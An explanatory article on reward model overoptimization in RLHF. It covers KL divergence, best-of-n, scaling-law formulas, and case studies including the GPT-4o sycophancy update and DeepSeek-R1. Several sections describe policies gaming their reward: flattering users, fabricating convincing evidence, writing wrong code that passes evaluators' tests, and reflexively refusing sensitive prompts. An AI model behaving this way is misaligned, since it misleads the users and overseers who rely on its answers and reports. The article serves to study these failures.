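# How far a policy can be optimized against a learned reward before quality falls

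## What is optimized, and how the amount of optimization is counted

When developers tune a language model to score well on a learned measure of quality, the score can keep rising after the real quality of the model's answers has stopped improving or begun to fall. This failure is called reward model overoptimization. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a good summary, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. Its predictions are right often enough to be useful, but it misjudges some answers that the language model seldom gives until it has been heavily optimized.

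### The policy and its reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and it writes by sampling from that distribution. In this sense the model is a *policy*, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The *reference policy*, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is the model before the optimization in question. It has usually already been trained on example answers to follow instructions.

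The score comes from a *reward model*. People find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, points out. Developers therefore collect comparisons: a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better. The reward model gives each response a single number, $r(x,y)$, and the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, converts two such numbers into the probability that a rater picks $y_1$ over $y_2$:

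$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

A one-point lead in score corresponds to a 73 percent chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead to an 88 percent chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Lambert derives the procedure step by step in *Lecture 2*. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore shifted each reward model's scores so that the reference policy averaged zero before comparing the models.

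With a reward model in hand, the simplest thing to do is *best-of-n*: draw $n$ responses from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest score. Nothing about the model changes, and the price is $n$ times as much writing for each answer. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) alters the model itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update to the policy's parameters makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective is

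$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where the second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

The *proxy reward* is the score that best-of-n or RLHF increases. The *gold reward* is whatever a given study treats as true quality. Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, describes what tends to happen to the proxy: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

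### Distance from the reference policy

Researchers could count optimization in training steps, or in the number of responses drawn, but neither count carries over from one method to the other. Most of them instead measure how far the policy has moved. The *KL divergence* (Kullback-Leibler divergence) of the optimized policy from the reference policy is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x) \, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

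averaged over prompts. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the optimized policy puts weight on responses that the reference policy rarely produced. A simple case from OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law*, a 2022 explainer, gives a feel for the scale. Suppose someone draws from the reference policy again and again until a response falls inside some chosen set. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of the probability of that set, so confining a policy to a set that holds one in a thousand of its responses takes log 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

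Best-of-n does something close to picking from the top $1/n$ of responses, which suggests a divergence of about $\log n$. The standard value is up to one nat lower:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The derivation is short. Let $u$ be the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score below a given response. For that response to win, the other $n-1$ draws must all score lower, so best-of-n multiplies its probability by $n u^{n-1}$. The average logarithm of this factor, taken over the responses that win, is the expression above. (It is in general only an upper bound on the true divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved.)

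The formula gives 1.8 nats at $n = 16$, 5.9 nats at $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 nats at $n = 60{,}000$. Each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many draws, so best-of-n is practical only for small amounts of optimization. OpenAI recommends reinforcement learning for larger amounts.

No such formula exists for reinforcement learning, so researchers estimate the divergence from responses that the policy generates during training. Developers also use the divergence to limit optimization, either by setting a cap on it, called a *KL budget*, or by relying on the penalty in the objective. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 control the policy through its KL distance from a reference policy.

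### Three responses, worked through

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes a case small enough to compute by hand. A prompt has only three possible responses, which we can call a good answer, a mediocre answer and an exploit.

| Response | Probability under the reference policy | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
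| Mediocre answer | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Exploit | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

True quality here means the probability that a response is acceptable. The proxy score is 60 percent true quality and 40 percent an irrelevant feature that happened to earn credit in the preference data. The exploit contains a lot of that feature. The proxy looks sound on ordinary output because the exploit hardly ever appears there. It correctly ranks about 92 percent of pairs of different responses drawn from the reference policy.

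Gans follows the example to its limit, where a policy under unrestrained optimization gives the exploit every time and quality sinks to 0.4. Best-of-n shows the path to that limit. The exploit has the highest proxy score, so it wins whenever it appears at all among the $n$ draws, which happens with probability $1 - 0.98^n$. The mediocre answer wins only if every single draw is mediocre, with probability $0.49^n$. In all other cases the good answer wins. Weighting the three qualities by these probabilities gives

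$$\text{expected quality} = 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.98^n - 0.3 \times 0.49^n$$

| n | Exploit wins | Mediocre answer wins | Expected proxy reward | Expected quality | KL by the standard formula | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 49.0% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.0% | 24.0% | 0.587 | 0.808 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 7.8% | 5.8% | 0.613 | 0.844 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 14.9% | 0.3% | 0.623 | 0.824 | 1.20 | 0.75 |
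| 16 | 27.6% | 0.0% | 0.626 | 0.762 | 1.84 | 1.01 |
| 64 | 72.6% | 0.0% | 0.635 | 0.537 | 3.17 | 2.45 |

Quality rises from 0.74 to 0.84 and then falls to 0.54, while the proxy reward keeps rising. The two powers in the formula explain this shape. Selection quickly eliminates mediocre answers, since $0.49^n$ is close to zero by $n = 8$. The exploit is rare and comes to dominate the selected answers more slowly. Quality therefore improves before it declines, and someone who stopped looking at $n = 4$ would have no reason to suspect the proxy.

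The *turning point* is the amount of optimization at which gold reward is highest. Here it is $n = 4$, or 0.64 nats by the standard formula. Beyond it is *overoptimization*, where more proxy reward brings less gold reward. The further gain in proxy reward comes from choosing the exploit more often. This is *reward hacking*, which means gaining proxy reward through the proxy's errors rather than through better work.

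A developer may not care about the exact peak, since quality at $n = 5$ is within a thousandth of quality at $n = 4$. *Withstandable optimization* is the amount of optimization that can be applied against a training signal before gold reward falls by a stated margin. If the developer accepts a loss of up to 0.05 from the peak, the limit is $n = 11$, or 1.5 nats. If the policy only has to do no worse than the reference policy, the limit is $n = 18$, or 1.9 nats. A figure for withstandable optimization is incomplete without both the margin and the method of optimization.

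In the same three-response example, quality peaks at a different point when the optimization method changes. In RLHF, the policy that exactly maximizes the objective above multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. As $\lambda$ falls from a large value, this policy's quality peaks at 0.86 after 0.60 nats of exact divergence, with $\lambda$ near 0.035. Best-of-n, with the same responses, proxy and true quality, peaked at 0.84 after 0.47 nats.

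Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare amounts of optimization between algorithms, and OpenAI warns that "not all nats are equal." A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without changing either the proxy or the gold score. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behavior a great deal while adding very few nats. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike. Proxy reward is therefore a possible second measure of optimization, although its scale is specific to one reward model.

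### How this differs from overfitting

Overoptimization differs from overfitting. A model overfits when it memorizes its training examples, so its accuracy rises on those examples and falls on new ones, even though the task is the same. In overoptimization, the policy gets better at the proxy on both old and new prompts, but the proxy, as Lambert explains, was an imperfect metric from the start. A policy may learn to write long, confident answers that score well but don't help anyone, or to repeat rare tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) because a quirk of the reward model gives them a high score.

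The three-response example shows overoptimization without overfitting. Best-of-n trains nothing and the figures in the table are exact expectations, so the policy has no training set to memorize, but quality still falls. A test on held-out prompts, the standard check for overfitting, will therefore not detect overoptimization if it uses the same proxy, and detecting it requires another measure of quality.

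The two failures overlap. Gao and colleagues note that overfitting can count as a special case of Goodhart's law, where the score on a finite sample is the proxy and general performance is the goal. A reward model can also overfit the comparisons it was trained on, and the policy may then exploit the resulting errors. More comparisons should reduce these errors, but they will do little about a mistake that most raters share.

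### What stands in for true quality

The turning point depends on a second measure of quality, and every candidate has drawbacks. Human ratings come closest to what developers want, but they are expensive and slow to collect. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for preference data costs about half a million dollars, with deliveries over six weeks, and expects teams to throw out much of the early batches. Tracing a whole curve takes many ratings because the differences in quality are small. In the example, a study would need nearly 3,000 yes-or-no ratings at each of $n = 4$ and $n = 8$ for the gap in quality between them to be twice its standard error.

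Ratings also contain errors, since raters tend to favor length and flattery. Gao and colleagues describe a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as though it was grasping a ball. Optimization against a perfect model of those raters would still have failed in this way.

Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by simulation. They used a large reward model as the gold standard, labeled the comparisons with it, and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. Gold scores then require only computing time, so researchers can collect as many as they want. The simulation is less realistic, because the gold model and its proxies may resemble each other more than a reward model resembles a person, and because it leaves out the gap between what raters choose and what they actually want. Lambert's *Lecture 9* describes a compromise that Anthropic has used, in which researchers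 split the human comparisons in half and train two reward models, one to optimize against and one to evaluate with. Each model gets only half the training data. This method exposes errors specific to one reward model, but both models will share any bias common to the raters.

Some tasks have answers that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or an instruction to write only in lowercase. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that the label is then free. But no program can check whether advice was kind or an explanation was clear. Checkers also have gaps, and models in training sometimes exploit the grader or the test software without solving the task.

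For everything else, the cheap option is an AI judge, a language model that reads responses and scores them or picks the better one. According to a chapter summary from the publisher Manning, AI judges cost a fraction of what human labels cost, but using them trades noise for bias, because human raters disagree a lot but lean less in any one direction, while AI judges are consistent, including in their mistakes. Averaging more verdicts reduces noise but not bias. If the judge and the proxy share a bias, gold reward can keep rising with proxy reward, and the measured turning point will come too late or never appear.

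## What human ratings show, in experiments and in released models

Researchers can locate the turning point directly by training a series of policies to different distances from the reference policy and paying people to rate each one's output. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues did this at OpenAI with summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Human preference for the summaries rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference. Later studies with human raters and companies' own accounts of released models leave little doubt that the effect is real, but they provide much less information about where quality starts to fall.

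### Summaries of Reddit posts

The task was to summarize a post in fewer than 48 tokens. The team trained a reward model on contractors' comparisons and optimized policies against it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. In the overoptimization experiment, the weight of the KL penalty varied between policies, so some drifted further from the reference policy than others.

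Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the ones that Reddit users had written for their own posts. Light optimization raised the share of comparisons that the policy won. With more optimization, the share was lower than the reward model predicted, and then it dropped. Eventually the reward model became "anti-correlated with human preferences," meaning that higher scores tended to go to summaries that people liked less.

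One policy, whose summaries appear in the paper's appendix, had moved 250 nats from the reference policy. Best-of-n would need about $10^{109}$ draws to get that far, so only training can reach this region. Stiennon and colleagues plotted the peak but gave no number for it in their text, and they ran the experiment on a single early reward model. The shape of the curve is more useful for later work than the exact values on it.

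The label counts in the same appendix may explain why the reward model failed on heavily optimized summaries. Only about 2,600 of its roughly 47,000 training comparisons included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Nearly all the other summaries came from people, models trained to imitate people, or mild best-of-n selection. The reward model therefore had little chance to learn what a heavily optimized summary looks like, let alone which of two is worse.

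The team measured at least one bias in its later reward models, toward longer summaries. Labelers made small edits that improved existing summaries. When an edit also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the new version 76 percent of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 63 percent of the time. The policies also learned to write longer summaries. Labelers preferred the best policy's summaries to the human-written ones in roughly 70 percent of comparisons, and in about 65 percent after the team adjusted for length.

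Quality starts to fall sooner when the proxy is worse. The team also ran best-of-n with up to 2,048 draws, or 6.6 nats, against several reward models and against ROUGE, an older automatic metric that counts word overlap with a reference summary. Human preference peaked earlier and at a much lower level when optimizing against ROUGE than against the reward models. ROUGE agreed with labelers on about 57 percent of pairs when both summaries came from models trained by imitation. On pairs from a policy trained with human feedback, it agreed on about 50 percent, no better than chance, while the reward models agreed on 62 percent. A proxy's measured accuracy therefore holds only for the kind of policy that wrote the test pairs.

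The labelers also rated summaries from best-of-n and PPO as similar in quality when the two had the same average proxy reward, although the PPO policy had moved further from the reference policy. This was early human evidence that a nat of KL divergence from the reference policy has a different effect under best-of-n than under reinforcement learning, as Gao and colleagues later found in simulation.

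The human judgments that served as this study's gold reward were noisy, even though the researchers trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their agreement throughout. Labelers agreed with researchers on 77 percent of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on 73 percent.

### Web answers: best-of-n against reinforcement learning

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references. They started from a policy that imitated people using a text-only browser, then optimized it against a reward model trained on about 16,000 comparisons. They did this both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Raters preferred the best-of-64 answers to the starting policy's answers 68 percent of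 the time, compared with 58 percent for the policy trained by reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods gave little improvement over best-of-n alone.

Best-of-64 amounts to 3.2 nats. Up to that point the team saw no sign of overoptimization, since a second reward model, trained on separate comparisons, predicted the human ratings well. They suspected that reinforcement learning overoptimized the reward model more easily, because most of the comparisons used to train it came from imitation and best-of-n policies, so the training data again did not cover the policy being scored.

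But the ten-point difference has other possible causes, as the team acknowledged. Best-of-64 uses far more computation on each answer, and it can visit many more websites and judge with hindsight which visits helped. It also needs no tuning, whereas a badly tuned reinforcement learning run may have learned less. The WebGPT ratings are good evidence that the same reward model can improve answers more under one method than under another, but they don't show whether the reinforcement learning policy had passed its peak or never reached it.

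### A held-out preference model in place of raters

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) relied mainly on Anthropic's split-half design, in which a held-out reward model scores the policy, so that people would not have to rate every snapshot of a training run. They repeated this with reward models and policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

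Early in training, the reward model being optimized and the held-out reward model gave the policy similar average scores. In the run described in most detail, the scores diverged after about 150,000 training samples, and the model being optimized gave the higher average score from then on. Larger reward models were more robust to optimization than smaller ones. When a policy was trained against a small reward model, the 52-billion-parameter model eventually gave it low scores.

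The held-out score may keep rising long after 150,000 samples, because a gap opens as soon as some of the gain in proxy reward fails to carry over. If the two reward models share a mistake, the gap can open too late or stay too small, as Bai and colleagues warned. The 150,000 figure counts training samples, so it does not transfer to a run with a different batch size or learning rate.

The same runs gave a simple rule for the proxy. For much of training, the reward rose in a nearly straight line when plotted against the square root of the KL divergence:

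$$\text{gain in proxy reward} \;\propto\; \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Bai and colleagues explained this by considering a small shift, of size $\varepsilon$, away from the reference policy during training. The reward changes in proportion to $\varepsilon$ because the reference policy was not already optimal for this reward. The KL divergence has its minimum, zero, at the reference policy, so it grows in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. Doubling the gain in reward therefore quadruples the KL divergence.

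The team found it striking that the line held for so long. They took this as a hint that most of RLHF stays close enough to the starting point for the approximation to work, and they guessed, without proof, that the line might be an upper limit on the reward available at a given distance. But the line describes proxy reward, and a policy can follow it exactly after gold reward has stopped rising, so it can't be used to predict when gold reward will peak.

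The KL penalty had little effect. The team set its weight to 0.001, and the divergence was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty seldom reduced the reward by more than 0.1 points. They thought it might be "wholly unnecessary."

Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare snapshots of some policies and converted their choices into Elo scores, a rating scale borrowed from chess. The policies improved a good deal over training, but less than the reward models predicted. This is a milder failure than the reversal that Stiennon and colleagues found.

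Overoptimization had been clearer earlier in the project, when some policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. The reward was based on human comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The policy's scores on harmlessness prompts had reached the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. Policies learn to refuse easily and then have trouble finding a better reply. The data collection made this worse. Crowdworkers on the harmlessness task had picked the *more* harmful of two replies, so the comparisons contained almost no examples of a thoughtful answer to a bad request.

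That policy had been optimized too far on one component of the reward and not far enough on another. Reporting a single turning point for a mixed reward hides this. The team partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

### When the rater is the proxy

These studies treat human ratings, or a model of them, as the true measure of quality. Nakano and colleagues already doubted this, because their raters judged answers by the references supplied. That rewarded a policy for picking references that raters would find convincing, even if those references did not represent the evidence fairly.

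In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the worry on two tasks with known right answers. In one, the policy read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test in the benchmark. The team drew 250 questions from each task. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

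For the reading questions, the team tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare the replies of two chatbots. The team had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for them. They saw that their evaluators mostly wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the human verdicts, compared with 0.49 for actual correctness and 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

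| Training signal | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, model of judged arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, model of Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. Under the first signal in the table, evaluators ended up with more wrong verdicts than random guessing would have produced. With 250 questions, a six-point rise in approval could be due to chance, but the increase in accepted errors is much larger, and between 71 and 90 percent of individual evaluators got worse. The evaluators had not stopped trying. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the students spent slightly longer on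 the later programs than on the earlier ones.

The trained policies invented more convincing evidence, and their arguments no longer contradicted themselves. Their programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators resorted to running their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead in a comparison run, correctness improved and the policy's remaining errors misled people far less often.

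The study's evidence now looks weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had cut the reading passages, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. Using an AI model to read the passages, they estimated that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage. Under these conditions, training could make the policy's answers more convincing but not more accurate. When they reran the original setup, the trained policy chose the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time.

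Chandna and colleagues then restored the full passages, switched to a newer language model and made a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent as proxy reward rose, the opposite of the original finding. They blame the missing text for the whole effect, but one of their runs casts doubt on that. When they cut the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy was barely above chance but no longer fell as proxy reward rose. So the newer model, or one of the smaller changes, had removed the decline even without the full passages. They reran one of the three setups and did not repeat the human ratings.

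Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that popular training software often truncates text, and that a reward model without the passage simulates a rater who has no time to check a long document. The second point is somewhat convincing, because rushed raters are common. The first is weak, because a developer who noticed that a policy could not see the text it was asked about would fix the problem before training further.

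The flat accuracy on the reading task is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. The programming result is more reliable, although truncation also affected about a third of its prompts and nobody has rerun it with the full text. Still, the ratings came from people who had not taken part in the training. They accepted far more wrong outputs after it because the policies, trained on an imitation of human judgment, had learned tricks that also worked on people.

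A curve that uses human approval as the gold reward can therefore miss a fall in quality. Approval rose in all three of Wen and colleagues' setups, so a study that measured only approval would have found steady improvement and no turning point. Approval probably stays close to quality when raters can check the work easily, as with a 48-token summary of a short post. On long or technical work, approval may start to fall only after quality has, or may never fall.

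### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI rolled out on April 24 and 25, 2025. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. Lambert quotes its reply to a user who claimed to feel like both a "god" and a "prophet": "That's incredibly powerful. You're stepping into something very big." ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

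The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's reinforcement learning already combined several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. OpenAI believes the update's changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Thumbs-up data can favor agreeable answers, and the company suspected that changes to how the model used memory and fresher data also contributed.

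OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. Its offline evaluations, which run a candidate model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did its A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users given the new model with those of everyone else. No evaluation measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers who talked with the model before launch thought its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the positive test results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

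The A/B test was unlikely to expose this error. It relied on thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the new reward signal was also built from thumbs-up ratings. If people press thumbs-up for agreement, a more agreeable model scores higher in both training and the test. The testers' impressions were the only evidence that did not depend on whether users enjoyed the answer.

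The episode is weaker evidence about the amount of optimization. OpenAI changed the proxy and other parts of training at the same time, and its account includes no step count, KL divergence or series of snapshots, so outsiders can't tell whether a shorter run on the same signals would have produced a better model or only a less sycophantic one. OpenAI also called its diagnosis an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal to see whether the behavior went away.

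The kind of human feedback probably matters too. Paid raters follow written instructions and judge other people's conversations, while users judge answers about their own lives, in the moment and without instructions. Chandna and colleagues criticize Wen and colleagues but accept that training on user feedback has led production models to mislead people. They consider such training importantly different from training on raters' feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

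### DeepSeek-R1's four hundred steps

Unlike OpenAI's account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports how many steps the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a released model against a learned reward, and why it did not train for longer.

The team chose not to use learned rewards for mathematics, programming and logic, because they had seen policies exploit neural reward models in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also have taken more computation and complicated training. They scored answers with fixed rules instead. The final answer to a mathematics problem had to match the known solution, and a program had to pass its tests. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, on these rewards for 10,400 steps of 512 responses each, or about 5.3 million responses.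 Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

No rule can score helpfulness, so R1 also needed a learned reward. The team trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. They meant the reward to capture human preferences, but an AI model rather than human raters chose the better response in each pair. To guard against known biases, the team had the AI judge compare each pair four times with the responses in random order, discarded pairs with close scores, and kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length.

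Even so, Guo and colleagues used the preference rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last stage of reinforcement learning. They write in their preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that more steps with this signal "may lead to reward hacking." They report having seen this happen with the helpfulness reward model, when the policy exploited the model's flaws and did worse on complex reasoning tasks. The reward model was not built to judge those tasks, so a developer who tracked only helpfulness would have missed the decline.

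The short period of training on preference rewards seems to have had a large effect. Over the whole last stage, R1's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general helpfulness, rose from 62 to 88 percent, and its score on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, rose from 76 to 92. Its results in mathematics and programming improved slightly. An earlier stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning had barely changed the helpfulness scores, so most of their gain in the last stage probably came from the preference rewards and the general prompts used with them.

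It is harder to say how much of the improvement was real. AI judges score both benchmarks, and the team had used Arena-Hard's prompt format to collect the judgments behind the reward model. Training and testing therefore shared a way of judging, as they did at OpenAI with the thumbs-up buttons. The checked tasks are better evidence. They show no visible damage to reasoning after 400 steps, but they don't measure whether the answers were still becoming more helpful by then.

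Guo and colleagues do not explain how they chose 400 steps, and the figure is hard to apply to another model. If the last stage kept the earlier batch size, its final 400 steps covered about 205,000 responses, an unstated share of them scored by the preference rewards. That total is close to the 150,000 samples at which Bai and colleagues' two reward models diverged, but this is probably a coincidence because the models, rewards and algorithms have so little in common. Readers also cannot convert the steps into nats. In the earlier stages DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so even the KL divergence in its training objective measured the distance from a recent version of the model, not from the model at the start of training.

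## Experiments with a simulated gold reward model

Researchers need gold scores at many distances from the reference policy, and for many reward models, to fit a formula to the curve of quality against optimization. Gao and colleagues could collect that many scores in their 2022 study, the founding one on how overoptimization scales, because they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They found that gold reward rises and then falls along a simple curve, with one formula for best-of-n and a different one for reinforcement learning.

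### The setup

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy, already trained to imitate human-written answers, wrote pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model scored them. The response with the higher gold score was always labeled as preferred. The team produced 100,000 comparisons, set aside 10 percent for testing and trained the proxy reward models on the other 90,000. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The team excluded two smaller ones because they did barely better than chance and did not fit the trends.

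The team then optimized the policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. They ran PPO without a KL penalty, except in one experiment on the penalty. They also scaled the gold scores so that a gold reward of 1 means one standard deviation above the reference policy's average.

For best-of-n, a single large batch of $N$ responses to a prompt is enough to trace the whole curve, thanks to an estimator that Nakano and colleagues had used for WebGPT. Sort the batch by proxy score, lowest first. In a random draw of $n$ responses from the batch, the response in position $i$ wins if all the others come from the $i-1$ positions below it, which happens with probability

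$$\binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

Averaging the gold scores with these weights estimates what best-of-n would earn, for every $n$ up to $N$.

### Two formulas

Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$. Bai and colleagues had already found that proxy reward rises in a nearly straight line when plotted against $d$. For gold reward, Gao and colleagues fitted

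$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and can change with the proxy. In both formulas, $a$ drives the gain and $b$ drives the loss that eventually overtakes it. Gao and colleagues link the two constants to different categories of Goodhart's law. The subtracted term inside the brackets grows in proportion to $d$ under best-of-n but only with the logarithm of $d$ under reinforcement learning, where the decline is therefore much more gradual. Some secondary accounts wrongly give both methods the same formula.

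The team chose both formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fitted and extrapolated best, rather than deriving them from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, and the team warned that it probably fails close to the reference policy. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ fixes the slope, but this version extrapolated much worse. They also tried a power law, $d\,(a - b\,d^{\gamma})$, which needs a third constant. The best fits had a small $\gamma$, which makes the power law close to the logarithmic formula, because $(d^{\gamma} - 1)/\gamma$ approaches $\log d$ as $\gamma$ approaches zero.

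The evidence that quality rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence that it follows the logarithmic formula for reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested that formula on direct preference optimization (DPO) and two related methods, which train the policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgments of summaries as the gold measure. The formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well.

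### Where each curve turns

The turning point is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $a - 2bd$, so gold reward peaks at $d = a/(2b)$, and substituting this into the formula gives a peak of $a^2/(4b)$. (A caption in the paper gives $a/(2b)$ as the maximum score, but that is the location of the maximum.) For reinforcement learning the slope is

$$\frac{dR_{\mathrm{RL}}}{dd} = a - b\log d - b$$

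which is zero when $\log d = a/b - 1$. At that point the bracket $a - b \log d$ equals $b$, so the peak is $b$ times the turning point.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Turning point, in $d$ | $a/(2b)$ | $e^{a/b - 1}$ |
| Gold reward at the turning point | $a^2/(4b)$ | $b\,e^{a/b - 1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone, in $d$ | $a/b$ | $e^{a/b}$ |

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.3$ for reinforcement learning (round numbers for illustration, not fitted values), gold reward peaks at about 3.1 when $d = e^{2.33} \approx 10.3$, a KL divergence of about 106 nats. It falls back to the reference policy's level at about 786 nats. Under this formula, gold reward always returns to that level at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the KL divergence of the peak. For best-of-n, the factor is four.

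The curve is also flat near its top. Dividing the reinforcement learning formula by its peak value, and writing $x$ for $d$ as a multiple of the turning point, leaves

$$\frac{R_{\mathrm{RL}}}{\text{peak}} = x\,(1 - \log x)$$

This stays above 0.95 for $x$ between about 0.70 and 1.33. In the example, a developer who can accept losing 5 percent of the peak gain may stop anywhere between 52 and 189 nats. Withstandable optimization at that margin is therefore 189 nats, nearly twice the turning point.

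### Testing the formulas on new data

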